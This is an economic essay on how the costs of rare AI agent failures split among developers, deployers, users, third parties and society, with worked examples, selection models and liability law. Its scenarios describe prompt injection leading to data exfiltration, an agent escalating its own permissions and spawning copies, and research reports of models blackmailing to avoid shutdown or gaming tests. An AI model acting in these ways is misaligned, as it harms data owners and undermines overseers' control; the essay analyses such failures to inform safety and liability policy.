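# Who bears the costs when deployed AI agents fail in rare, high-stakes situations

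## The parties, the failures and the deployer's share

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as answering questions. It can read and send email, run code, change records and spend money, often for hours with nobody checking each step. A deployed agent does these things on real accounts and for real people. Almost all of its work is routine, but it occasionally meets a situation that rarely came up in testing, where a bad choice can lose millions of dollars or kill someone. The firm that deployed the agent bears part of the loss, and other people bear the rest. The firm's share matters because the firm chooses the agent and decides whether to keep using it.

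### Five parties

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a supply chain of developers, deployers and users. The developer trains the underlying model. The deployer adapts the model to a particular job and uses the resulting agent or offers it to others; a chain may contain several deployers. The user is a person or business that uses the agent under an agreement with the deployer. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they choose the setting in which harm occurs. Nobody in the chain sees the whole system.

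Third parties and society are outside the chain and have signed no contracts in it. A third party is an identifiable person or business that is harmed without having dealt with the deployer. Society means taxpayers, public services and the wider public, who bear the costs that fall on no identifiable victim or that nobody else pays.

One firm can fill two roles. An AI company that trains a model and sells its own coding agent is both developer and deployer. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 entries in a public database of press reports about AI harms, found that the same organisation filled both roles in almost 45% of them. A bank that runs an agent in its own back office is both deployer and user, so the user's losses are the deployer's own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, classes this as internal deployment.

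Incident records give a rough idea of who gets hurt. *From Incidents to Insights* counts the public, meaning people going about ordinary life with no way to opt out, among the harmed in 39% of cases and users in 35%, with some overlap. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) sorted 499 incidents and found that most of them hurt people or organisations that were not using the system. But much of that harm came from deliberate misuse, such as deepfake fraud, so the finding is less informative about agents that fail at their job. An earlier analysis of 639 reports, cited in the same paper, found that the person harmed was nearly always the user. What enters these databases depends on press coverage, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often each group is harmed.

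### Three kinds of failure

In a security breach, an agent leaks or destroys data. For example, a payroll company's agent might handle email from client businesses. If one message contains hidden instructions, the agent could follow them by sending the bank details of 40,000 employees to an outside address and deleting the originals.

In a mishandled crisis, an agent responds badly to a user in danger. For example, a customer discussing an unpaid bill with a phone company's support agent writes that none of this will matter after tonight. The agent offers a payment plan and doesn't address the possible suicide risk.

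In a power-seeking action, an agent takes access or resources that nobody granted it. The term describes the agent's conduct, whether or not the software wants power. Suppose a freight company instructs its agent to reduce delivery delays. The agent finds an administrator's password in a log file, uses it to widen its own permissions, and rents servers on a business partner's account to run more copies of itself. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a low-stakes case has already occurred. A man in Australia wanted a place in a full fitness class and left it to his agent, which allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took another customer's spot. The gym and the customer who lost the spot are both third parties.

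Each invented failure begins with a triggering situation, a rare circumstance in which good and bad agents behave differently. Two payroll agents may do identical work for years until an email arrives with hidden instructions that one obeys and the other ignores.

### Expected loss and externality

The social loss from a failure, written L, is the total that everyone loses because of it, not counting payments between them. A firm planning ahead uses the expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by its probability. For example, a 10% chance of losing $100,000 is an expected loss of $10,000.

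Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example of how expected losses shape behaviour. An accident would cost its victims 100, and its probability is 15% if the injurer takes no care. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%; high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. Adding the cost of care to the expected loss gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best for the injurer and victims combined. An injurer who must pay for the whole loss faces those same totals and chooses moderate care, while one who pays for none of it takes no care.

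Now suppose the injurer bears half of any loss. Its own totals become 7.5, 8 and 10, so it takes no care, just as it would if it bore none of the loss. It switches to moderate care only once its share reaches 60%, the break-even point in this example.

The part of the loss that the injurer does not count is an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no say in it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of leaked personal data, which harms the individual far more than the firm and cannot be fully undone. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models data breaches with outside losses set at e times the firm's own. To compare industries, it uses assumed rather than measured values of e, ranging from 0.3 for retail to 1.5 for healthcare, with 1.0 for financial services. The firm's share of the total loss is 1/(1 + e), which gives about 77% in retail,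 50% in financial services and 40% in healthcare.

### Building up the deployer's share

The deployer's share, s, is the deployer's expected cost from a failure, from all sources, divided by the social loss. The nearest precedent is *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which models a deployer's "skin in the game" as the fraction of the societal cost that it has to bear. In that model, a deployer keeps spending on checks until another dollar of checking saves it only a dollar. If it bears a tenth of the cost of failures, it counts only a tenth of the benefit of preventing them. A planner acting for everybody would set the fraction at 1, and as it falls towards 0, the deployer stops checking.

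That single number hides several different costs. A deployer has losses of its own: lost data, repairs, staff time, interrupted business. It bears these even if no outsider ever hears of the failure. It may also owe damages, in which refunds and settlements belong too. A regulator may fine it. And it may suffer a reputational penalty, the profit it loses because customers, staff or investors trust it less, over and above the damages and fines. These later costs arrive only if somebody notices the failure and traces it to the firm, so each counts at its amount multiplied by the chance of that happening:

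s = (O + q₁D + q₂F + q₃R) / L

Here O stands for the deployer's own losses, D for damages, F for fines and R for the reputational penalty. Each q is the chance that the failure comes to light and leads to the corresponding cost. These three chances can differ a good deal. One newspaper story may drive customers away, while an injured person needs the money and patience to sue and evidence that a court will accept.

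The chance of a lawsuit has a large effect on what an injurer can expect to pay. In Shavell's example, an injurer causes a loss of $10,000 and faces a 50% chance of being sued. If damages equal the loss, the expected payment is only $5,000. Damages would have to be $20,000 for the expected payment to equal the loss.

Nobody has good figures for these chances. *From Incidents to Insights* could identify neither developer nor deployer in 9.4% of its incidents, but about 80% of those cases involved deepfakes, where the culprit concealed their identity. Such databases also omit failures that no one noticed. Firms seldom volunteer the information either. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported 33 of the incidents in those filings, fewer than 2%.

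The same study found that company filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and successful attacks, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Harm to the public at large rarely gives any one person a claim, and Allmendinger and colleagues think such harm probably never becomes a serious financial risk for the firm. The study covers only what companies disclosed, however, and a company might bear a cost without disclosing it, or disclose a risk that never costs it anything.

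### What the share does not measure

Blame is easier to shift than financial costs. *From Incidents to Insights* describes two attempts to shift it. When Sports Illustrated was accused of running articles by invented, AI-generated authors, its publisher pointed to an outside supplier. When a sepsis-prediction tool made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could tailor the tool themselves. Neither statement settles who bore the cost. Blame affects the deployer's share of the costs only when it drives customers away or helps someone win a legal case.

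A deployer's legal liability, its duty to compensate others, leaves out its own losses and lost customers, which are part of its share of the costs. Liability can also be far larger than that share, because victims do not sue or because the deployer lacks the money to pay.

The party that pays first may not bear the final cost. A deployer might refund its customers within a week and recover most of the money from an insurer or the developer a year later. The deployer's share includes only the losses the deployer does not recover, plus any later rise in its insurance premiums.

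A firm that passes accident costs on through higher prices still has an incentive to take care, provided that a safer firm has lower costs to pass on. In another of Shavell's examples, a product costs 10 to make, care costs 2, and the expected accident losses are 3 with care and 9 without. If firms must compensate every victim, a careful firm charges 15, so its customers fund the compensation. A careless rival would have to charge 19 and would lose those customers. The deployer's share therefore counts its costs before any price rise.

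### Why the share can exceed 1

A fine paid by the deployer goes to the public treasury, so society as a whole loses only what it spends on investigation and collection. Shavell makes the general point by adding up the gains and losses of a firm's owners, customers and victims. The liability payments cancel out, leaving the harm itself and the cost of precautions. Similarly, when a customer leaves, a rival gains most of the profit the deployer loses, so the social loss is little more than the trouble of switching and any drop in service.

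These transfers count in full in the numerator and mostly cancel out in the denominator. A failure that does $1 million of damage and brings a $3 million fine gives a share of at least 3 if the fine is certain. A share above 1 can be too high, because damages greater than the harm tend to produce too much precaution, as Shavell shows, and may lead firms to abandon useful activities. But where many failures go undetected, a penalty above the harm in the detected cases may only raise the average penalty across all failures to the level of the harm.

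### Putting a value on a death

Some of the losses are deaths, so calculating a party's share in money requires putting a monetary value on them. US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which the Environmental Protection Agency explains with an example. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a reduction in risk that would mean one fewer death among them over the next year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death, without knowing whose.

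The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) values a statistical life at $14.1 million for 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to the current figures for its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

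The method adds up what people would pay for small changes in risk. As EPA stresses, it does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. It suits a deployer's decision fairly well, because a company choosing an agent for a million users is changing a small risk for each of them. It suits the aftermath of a death much less well, because the victim is then a known person. A family's grief and the costs to emergency services need separate treatment, because the method starts from what people would pay to lower the risk.

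The conventions are also in dispute. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed using twice the adult figure for children, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes the economist Kip Viscusi's objection that there was "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach. In January 2026 EPA stopped putting dollar values on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, citing uncertainty in the estimates. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) points out that this effectively gave them no monetary value. An uncertain figure for a death has to be better than an accidental zero, but any share that depends on such a figure should be given as a range.

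Courts do not set damages by these values. Shavell notes that awards for the death of a young child are usually small because they are based largely on the financial support the parents would later have received. If a court awards $1 million for a death counted at $14.1 million in the social loss, the damages add only about 0.07 to the deployer's share, even when the award is certain.

### A $10 million failure, worked through

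In this example, which uses invented figures, the payroll agent's failure causes a social loss of $10 million. The payroll company spends $2 million on investigation and repairs. Its clients, the users, lose $3 million through missed pay runs and staff time. The clients' employees, who are third parties because they never dealt with the payroll company, suffer lost time and distress valued at $4 million. Police and other public bodies spend $1 million. The example assumes nobody uses the bank details to steal, so the total doesn't have to account for a thief's gains.

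There is a 60% chance that the failure comes to light. If it does, the company pays $1.5 million to its clients, $1 million to the employees and a fine of $500,000. Legal fees would add to the social loss but are set to zero here.

| $ million | Deployer | Users | Third parties | Society |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loss before compensation | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Payments to users | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
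| Payments to third parties | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Fine | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Loss after compensation, if the failure comes to light | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss after compensation, at a 60% chance | 3.8 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |

The payments move the loss between columns without changing its size, so the first row and the last two rows each add up to $10 million. The developer has no column because it reimburses nothing in this example.

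If the failure comes to light, some clients leave, and the company loses $1.5 million in future profit. Rivals gain that profit, and they are not among the four parties, so the table leaves out the loss and only the deployer's share includes it. Before any compensation, the share is 0.20. If the failure is certain to come to light, the share is (5.0 + 1.5)/10, or 0.65. If the chance of it coming to light is 60%, the share is (3.8 + 0.9)/10, or 0.47.

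If an email like this arrives once every twenty years (a yearly frequency f of 0.05) and the agent always obeys it, the expected social loss is $500,000 a year. The payroll company has reason to care about $235,000 of that.

If the fine were $6 million instead of $500,000, the deployer's share would rise to 1.2 once the failure became known. With a 60% chance of the failure becoming known, the expected share would still be only 0.8.

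### A public hospital, and a victim who is a customer

The definition is hard to apply to a public hospital that deploys an agent, because the taxpayers who fund the hospital are also part of society. Suppose the agent misreads scans and the hospital owes $3 million. If a state fund pays $2.5 million of that without reducing the hospital's budget, the people who chose the agent bear $500,000. If the hospital must find the whole sum, they bear all of it, although other patients may wait longer as a result. The workable boundary is the budget that the people choosing the agent have to live within. Money from outside that budget counts as society's share, even when both sums began as taxes. A fine counts toward the deployer's share if it shrinks that budget. Lost profit is mostly irrelevant, except where funding follows patients and patients can go elsewhere.

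The patient is also hard to classify. She has dealt with the hospital, so she is not a third party, but she may never have interacted with the agent that read her scan. She fits best among the users, because the hospital used the agent on her behalf and she can seek redress through her relationship with the hospital.

When the victim is also a customer, the deployer may pay for the harm in advance through a lower price. In Shavell's example of a product that costs 10, buyers who know the risks and expect no compensation add their expected accident losses to the price. They see the careless firm's product as costing 19 and the careful firm's as costing 15, so they buy from the careful firm even without liability. Similarly, if the payroll company's clients knew exactly how its agent would behave, they would demand a discount equal to their expected uncompensated loss of $2.1 million per failure,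 which would add 0.21 to the deployer's share. But these clients would learn nothing new from a failure and would have no reason to leave afterwards, so counting both the full discount and the full loss of customers would count the same distrust twice. Without the 0.09 from lost profit, the share would be 0.59.

Few buyers can tell a safe AI agent from an unsafe one. Shavell doubts that customers can judge very small risks, or the risks of products whose workings they do not understand, and a rare failure in an AI agent is both kinds of risk. Buyers who cannot tell the difference demand the same discount on both agents, so a deployer cannot charge more for choosing the safer one. This discount is a cost of being in the business and should not count toward the deployer's share.

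## Why a small share weakens selection for good rare-case behaviour

Suppose a company that handles billing for hospitals is choosing between two AI agents. Both process claims well, but agent B is faster and earns the company $200,000 a year more than agent A. However, if an attacker gets an email with hidden instructions past the company's filters, B is more likely than A to follow them and send out patient records. The company expects such an email about once a century, so it may never see this difference.

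Deployers select agents by choosing, keeping and copying some and dropping others. An agent's rare-case behaviour affects this selection mainly through the costs a deployer expects when it compares agents or suffers later. The billing company scales these costs down twice. It multiplies the social loss by a small probability, because the email hardly ever arrives, and then by s, the share of that loss it expects to bear. Patients, hospitals and public bodies bear the rest.

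By contrast, the company keeps most of the profit from handling claims faster, and claims arrive every day. A small everyday advantage in speed can therefore outweigh a large difference in what happens when the email comes, and a company that chooses by profit will then pick the faster agent.

Carefulness may make A slower, since an agent that stops to query an odd instruction holds up the work. But B might just be a newer model, or cheaper to run. The argument requires only that the company can't get B's everyday performance together with A's rare-case behaviour, and that the everyday difference is larger than the rare-case difference once the company counts only its share of the rare loss. The second premise is the most open to doubt. If the agents did equally well in daily work, any share above zero would favour A, provided the company could tell the two apart.

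### The break-even share

Let P be the yearly profit from agent A before any failures, and let g be the extra that B earns. The triggering situation occurs f times a year on average. Agent A fails in it with probability q_A and agent B with probability q_B, and either failure causes a social loss of L. The expected yearly profits are:

Agent A: P − f·q_A·s·L

Agent B: P + g − f·q_B·s·L

Writing Δq for q_B − q_A, agent A is the more profitable choice only if s·f·Δq·L is greater than g. The break-even share is therefore:

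s* = g / (f·Δq·L)

For the billing company, f is 0.01. Suppose A obeys the hidden instructions 10% of the time and B 30% of the time, so Δq is 0.2, and a leak causes a social loss of $500 million. Choosing B adds 0.01 × 0.2 × $500 million, or $1 million a year, to the expected social loss. Dividing the $200,000 gain by that $1 million gives a break-even share of 20%.

A company with a 5% share counts only $50,000 of the extra $1 million, so it chooses B and expects to be $150,000 a year better off. If B's extra profit comes from a real gain in output rather than business taken from rivals, society as a whole is $800,000 a year worse off.

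The same company would make the wrong choice for any g between $50,000 and $1 million. Above $1 million, B's everyday advantage outweighs its extra risk, so B is the better agent for society too.

Deployers make this mistake when a rare situation's expected harm is still large enough to matter and they bear little of it. Rarity alone does not cause the mistake. If the email came once in a thousand years, B would add only $100,000 a year to the expected social loss, and even a company that paid for the whole loss would be right to take the $200,000. The break-even share would be 200%. If the email came once a decade, the break-even share would be 2%, and the company with a 5% share would choose A.

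The formula also assumes that the company cares only about its average profit. A risk-averse company will give a $25 million bill more weight than its expected cost warrants, which lowers the break-even share. A manager who plans to leave in three years may give it less.

### Deployers that copy each other

Few companies work through a formula like this one. Many ask what their competitors use. Evolutionary game theory describes such copying with the replicator equation, in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the alternatives. If x is the proportion of deployers using the careful agent A, then:

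dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x)·(s·f·Δq·L − g)

The last bracket is A's profit advantage, so x rises when the deployers' share is above the break-even share and falls when it is below. The constant k sets how quickly profits change people's choices. The term x(1 − x) slows the change when nearly everybody uses the same agent, because there are few examples of the other to copy.

The table uses the billing company's figures and starts with half of deployers using each agent. With the assumed value of k, a $1 million advantage multiplies the ratio of A users to B users by about 2.7 each year.

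| Deployer's share | Extra loss the deployer counts, per year | A's profit advantage, per year | Proportion using A after ten years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | $0 | −$200,000 | 12% |
| 5% | $50,000 | −$150,000 | 18% |
| 20% | $200,000 | $0 | 50% |
| 50% | $500,000 | +$300,000 | 95% |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | +$800,000 | over 99% |

Raising the share from nothing to 5% slows the careful agent's decline without stopping it.

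Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in a simulation, reported in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had three language models, instructed to be either selfish or collective, write strategies for games that set individual interests against the group's. They then simulated 512 users who each compared payoffs with a random peer and tended to copy whoever was doing better. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the total payoff was low.

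In one of these games, a player can contribute one unit, which the game doubles and splits equally among everyone in the group. If the player keeps the unit, they gain 1 and the group, including the player, loses 2. The player, who stands in for the deployer, bears a quarter of that loss in a group of four and less than 2% in a group of 64. In both groups, the player would need to bear 50% of the loss to break even. The choice comes up in every round, so the simulation is evidence about small shares but not about rare events.

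### Expected costs and experienced ones

The replicator equation above uses average profits, as if each deployer could see the full record of both agents. Most see only their own results. Over five years, a company using B has about a 1% chance of a failure that A would have avoided (0.01 × 0.2 × 5). About 99% of deployers would notice only one difference between the agents, which is that B had earned them $1 million more.

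Suppose 1,000 such companies use B. Together they have about two extra failures a year, with a combined social loss of about $1 billion. Someone who saw all 1,000 companies' accounts and knew which agent each one used could find the pattern within a few years. An individual company would wait 500 years, on average, for one extra failure of its own.

A larger share helps much less when deployers learn from experience, because it raises what they pay when a rare failure happens but doesn't make such failures more frequent. At a 100% share, a company that plans ahead would choose A, because B costs it $1 million a year in expected losses and earns it $200,000. A company that goes by its own results would still see better results from B in 99 out of 100 five-year periods.

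Copying has the same weakness. In a typical year, a company that uses A and asks one B user about its results has a 99.7% chance of hearing good news. In the copying rule that Willis and colleagues used, the chance of copying a peer rises with the payoff gap but cannot exceed 100%. A $500 million disaster is 2,500 times as large as B's yearly advantage, but it can therefore at most deter the companies that hear of it from choosing B. Willis and colleagues faced a version of this problem when choosing how many games each agent should play before users compared results. Luck affected payoffs considerably after a few games but averaged out over many.

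Pooled records of failures would help, and insurers or the agents' developers are well placed to keep them. But the records depend on firms reporting their failures, which firms seldom do, and heavy penalties can make firms more eager to hide failures.

### Genes that are rarely used

Every individual in a population may carry and pass on a gene that only a fraction of them, φ, ever switch on. Van Dyken and Wade (2010) showed in *The Genetic Signature of Conditional Expression* that natural selection on such a gene is weaker, because it acts only on the individuals that use the gene. Suppose a mutation reduces an animal's number of offspring by 1% when the gene is active, and 5% of animals activate it. Averaged over all its carriers, the mutation reduces the number of offspring by 0.05%.

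When selection is this weak, it can be outweighed by drift, the chance differences in which individuals survive and breed. Harmful mutations then build up, and helpful ones spread less easily. Van Dyken and Wade found roughly the same effect whether a gene is silent in most individuals or silent most of the time. The second case resembles that of an agent waiting for an email that comes once a century.

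The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* provides a test. It grows as single cells for many generations while food lasts. When the cells starve, they gather into a multicellular body that spreads spores. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* (de Oliveira, Castillo Morales and colleagues, 2019) compared the genomes of 67 strains and picked out 1,650 genes with more than 90% of their activity in this social stage. These genes varied more between strains than other genes did.

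Competition between strains in the social stage might also have produced extra variation. Under one version of that theory, the variation should appear only at sites in a gene that change the resulting protein. De Oliveira and colleagues also found it at sites that leave the protein unchanged, as expected under weaker selection. They concluded that long periods of inactivity had most likely weakened selection on these genes.

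However, weak selection on a gene may also be part of the reason it is rarely used. *Neutral and adaptive explanations for an association between caste-biased gene expression*, a paper on social insects, points out that a gene already under weak selection may drift out of use in some individuals.

The parallel with AI agents has an important limit, because natural selection has no foresight. A deployer can read about an attack on another company, reproduce it in a test, and estimate the loss before it is attacked itself. A developer can change a model on purpose rather than wait for a chance mutation. The biology is therefore a better guide to deployers that learn from their own results than to deployers that plan. The theory also accounts for rarity but not for losses that fall on others, because a harmful mutation reduces its carriers' own offspring.

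### How much checking a deployer pays for

Deployers also decide how carefully to check the agents they have. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* models that decision with a "priced liability wedge", written ℓ, which is what the deployer pays for each unit of bad output that nobody catches. The deployer chooses a checking budget, m, that minimises:

C(m) + ℓ·(1 − τ)·(1 − v(m))·N

Here C(m) is the cost of checking, N is the amount of work the agents do, τ is the fraction of it that matches what people wanted, and v(m) is the fraction that somebody verifies. The second term is the deployer's cost from bad work that goes undetected.

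For example, suppose agents complete 100,000 tasks a year and get 1% of them wrong. Checking another 10% of the tasks costs $50,000 and catches 100 more errors, so it pays only if the deployer's loss per error, ℓ, is above $500. If each error does $5,000 of harm in total, the deployer has to bear more than 10% of that harm for the extra checking to pay.

As ℓ approaches zero and checking budgets collapse, firms in this model deploy unmonitored agents wherever automation is cheap, even on tasks that are too expensive to verify. The paper predicts that human experts will check agents in healthcare, financial services and defence, where failures are costly, and that agents will work without expert oversight where harms are diffuse or enforcement is weak.

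The model also predicts that deployers spend less on checking agents that are better aligned on average. A good everyday record would therefore lead a firm to check less, whether or not the agent behaves well in the rare situations that record leaves out. The model is only a sketch, however, and the paper does not test these predictions against what firms actually spend.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that firms always check their AI agents too little. In Pinter's model, agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to a task their owners never authorised, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the higher the chance of a common loss that hits every firm. Each firm is too small to affect that chance noticeably, so it ignores its own contribution.

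But diversion also leaves firms with less useful AI work to sell day to day. Firms then want fewer employees to go with that work, so wages fall and the remaining AI work becomes more profitable. This gives an agent that puts some weight on its firm's profit a reason to divert less. The threat of a common loss weakens that reason, because it lowers the expected profit from useful work without changing the agent's reward for the unauthorised task.

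The same mechanism works in reverse when all firms verify more. Wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and some of the temptation to divert comes back. Pinter finds that more verification does not necessarily make people better off if AI capacity stays the same, but a small, coordinated shift of spending from capacity to verification can. Both results depend on how labour markets respond, and neither gives the billing company a reason to worry more about patients' records.

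### Firms and developers that care anyway

Shame alone may stop people who run companies from using an agent that might leak patients' records. If the billing company will give up c dollars a year to avoid causing such a leak, it chooses A when s·f·Δq·L + c is greater than g. With a 5% share, c has to be more than $150,000 a year. That is a modest sum for a large company, and some would gladly pay it. But a rival that did not care would be $150,000 a year better off and could use the money to cut its prices, so a scruple of this size is easier to keep when competition is weak.

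A developer that cares could do more, because it can make every model it sells careful, so that deployers cannot get a less careful one from it. Developers do sometimes make costly decisions for the sake of safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi discusses a list of such decisions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered in the company's defence, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering aggressively for biological risks. Thezvi agrees that the decisions came at substantial cost. But Nathan Calvin, the critic whom Amodei was answering, had pointed out that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk.

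One company's mixed record is not enough to show how developers in general behave. But developers sell to deployers, so when deployers choose agents on speed and price, developers have a commercial reason to compete on those qualities.

### Tests that stage the rare situation

The billing company can measure Δq directly by writing such an email itself and sending it to both agents a thousand times, instead of waiting a century for a real one. This is the best answer to the problem of experience, because it lets the company test a rare event many times.

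Testing does less for a company with a small share. The company in the example already knew that Δq was 0.2 and still chose B, so it has no financial reason to pay for a test that would show the same number. A company with a 30% share that had wrongly assumed the agents were equally safe would gain $100,000 a year from the test, because it would switch to A, giving up $200,000 of profit to avoid $300,000 of expected cost.

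Choosing agents by their test scores also favours agents that are good at tests. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models. Each model was a set of "beliefs", and each belief had a test score and a separate true value. Models with better scores contributed more to the next generation. A belief counted as deceptive if it scored well but did harm.

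In Eicher's simulation, when scores and true values were unrelated, the expected share of deceptive beliefs was a quarter at the start, and selection raised it to about 35%. When the two matched perfectly, the share fell to zero. In another version, beliefs came from separate clusters, and the deceptive cluster supplied a tenth of them at the start, but the final populations were still 32% deceptive on average. Deception fell significantly only when the tests changed over time, evaluators got better at judging true value, and new beliefs kept entering the population. The simulated beliefs are pairs of numbers, so the percentages are not estimates for real agents. The simulation does show how selecting hard on a roughly accurate test can increase deception.

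A test can also become misleading when developers train on it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude models on dilemmas resembling one of the company's own tests. The models did better on that test but no better on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it. A billing company that relied on the published score would overestimate how much the model's behaviour had improved.

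### Whether everyday behaviour predicts rare behaviour

Deployers might get good rare-case behaviour without paying extra for it, if agents that are honest and sensible in daily work are also honest and sensible when a strange email arrives. Choosing agents on everyday performance would then select for both.

Claude 4, an earlier generation of Anthropic's models, is a counterexample. Most of its training for good conduct consisted of ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used models for chat. But when researchers gave the Claude 4 models tools and put them in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. After ruling out other explanations, Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame gaps in the training. Where it gave no guidance, the models seem to have relied on what they had learned earlier, including science fiction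 about AI.

Later experiments by the same team are more encouraging. They started with a version of Claude that misbehaved in 22% of the test dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Training it on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

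The team then matched that last result with less than 1/28 as much text, none of it about an AI facing temptation. In this text, a person asks for advice about an ethical problem and the AI answers thoughtfully. The model trained on it also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Gains from such documents and stories lasted through later training.

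So only some training carries over to situations very unlike it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail after training on dilemmas like those in the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Their good results are also the best of many attempts, on older models and mostly on fictional dilemmas. A deployer choosing an agent today would be unwise to assume that its everyday good conduct will carry over to rare, high-stakes situations.

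A deployer is also unlikely to be able to tell from daily work which kind of training its agent received. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing different sets of intended values, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values, depending on the documents. Two agents with the same final training might therefore handle claims in the same way but respond differently to the email.

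Deployers can also disrupt a model's good behaviour in rare cases. Kutasov and colleagues found that, in one of the fictional dilemmas, which tempted the model to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Businesses often choose their own names for agents. It is unknown whether the name affects behaviour in real work or in newer models.

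The advice material in these experiments came to about 3 million tokens, or word fragments, which is encouragingly small by the standards of model training. If careful agents cost so little extra to make and are no slower in use, g could be small. If g were $10,000 a year, the billing company's break-even share would be 1%, and a company with a 5% share would choose the careful agent, provided it could tell which agent that was.

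## What law and contracts make the deployer pay

If the billing company's agent sends out patient records, the patients bear the loss first. The law shifts some of that loss to the company only if a patient has suffered a kind of loss that courts compensate, can prove fault or a defect, can prove what caused the harm, and has not given up the claim in a contract. Regulators may also fine the company. In the formula for the deployer's share, these rules determine the damages (D), the fines (F) and the chances of having to pay them.

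### Fault, and liability without fault

*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that negligence is the default rule in the United States. The victim must show that a firm failed to act as a reasonable person would, and that this failure caused the harm. In California, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to a legislative analysis of *AB 316* (California Legislature, 2025). Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm however careful it was.

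A negligence rule is better for the deployer than strict liability and worse for users and third parties, because under negligence a deployer that took reasonable care pays nothing and the victims bear the whole loss.

Negligence law can give deployers a strong reason to be careful even if they pay only a small share of losses on average, provided that courts can tell careful firms from careless ones. In Shavell's accident example, if courts treat moderate care as reasonable, a careless injurer expects to pay 15 in damages, while a careful one spends 3 on care and owes nothing. The injurer therefore takes care, even though its victims still bear an expected loss of 10.

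Courts sometimes apply the Learned Hand test, under which a firm is negligent only if prevention would have cost less than the expected harm. The billing company would fail that test by choosing agent B, since agent A reduces its profit by $200,000 a year but avoids $1 million a year in expected losses. A company that foresaw such a ruling would choose A. But the court would need to know how often these emails arrive and how often each agent obeys them, and the victims would have trouble finding that out.

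Judges may instead look at common practice, so B may look reasonable if most billing companies use it. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while norms about reasonable practice are still forming.

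US product liability is stricter in places, making manufacturers pay for flaws that arise in manufacturing, such as a faulty sensor, even when they weren't at fault. But Herbosch points out that most wrong AI outputs come from training, which courts usually treat as part of the design, and that a design is generally defective only if the maker could reasonably have made it safer. The victim therefore has to prove something close to negligence.

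The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316 and in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) reports that the bill's author justified it by citing cases of AI coaxing children into self-harm or suicide.

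The law helps users and third parties only a little. It creates no new duty to pay, and defendants may still contest causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else.

When a failure is rare, the deployer's best remaining defence may be that it was unforeseeable. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) notes that a developer cannot predict which error a model will make, and a user cannot predict the steps an agent will choose. Some scholars reply that courts should ask only whether failures of that general type were foreseeable. Under that test, the billing company could hardly claim that hidden instructions in an email were unforeseeable, even if nobody had seen that exact trick before.

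### Proving what caused the harm

Even if a court accepts that choosing B was careless, a patient must still show that A would have kept the records safe. In the earlier example, A obeys hidden instructions 10% of the time and B 30% of the time. If B would also obey every email that A obeys, then A would have ignored two-thirds of the emails that B obeyed. Civil courts usually require that a claim be more likely true than not, so 67% is enough and the company pays in full.

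But if A obeyed 20% of the time, it would have resisted only a third of those emails. The patient would then recover nothing, even though choosing B raised the risk by half.

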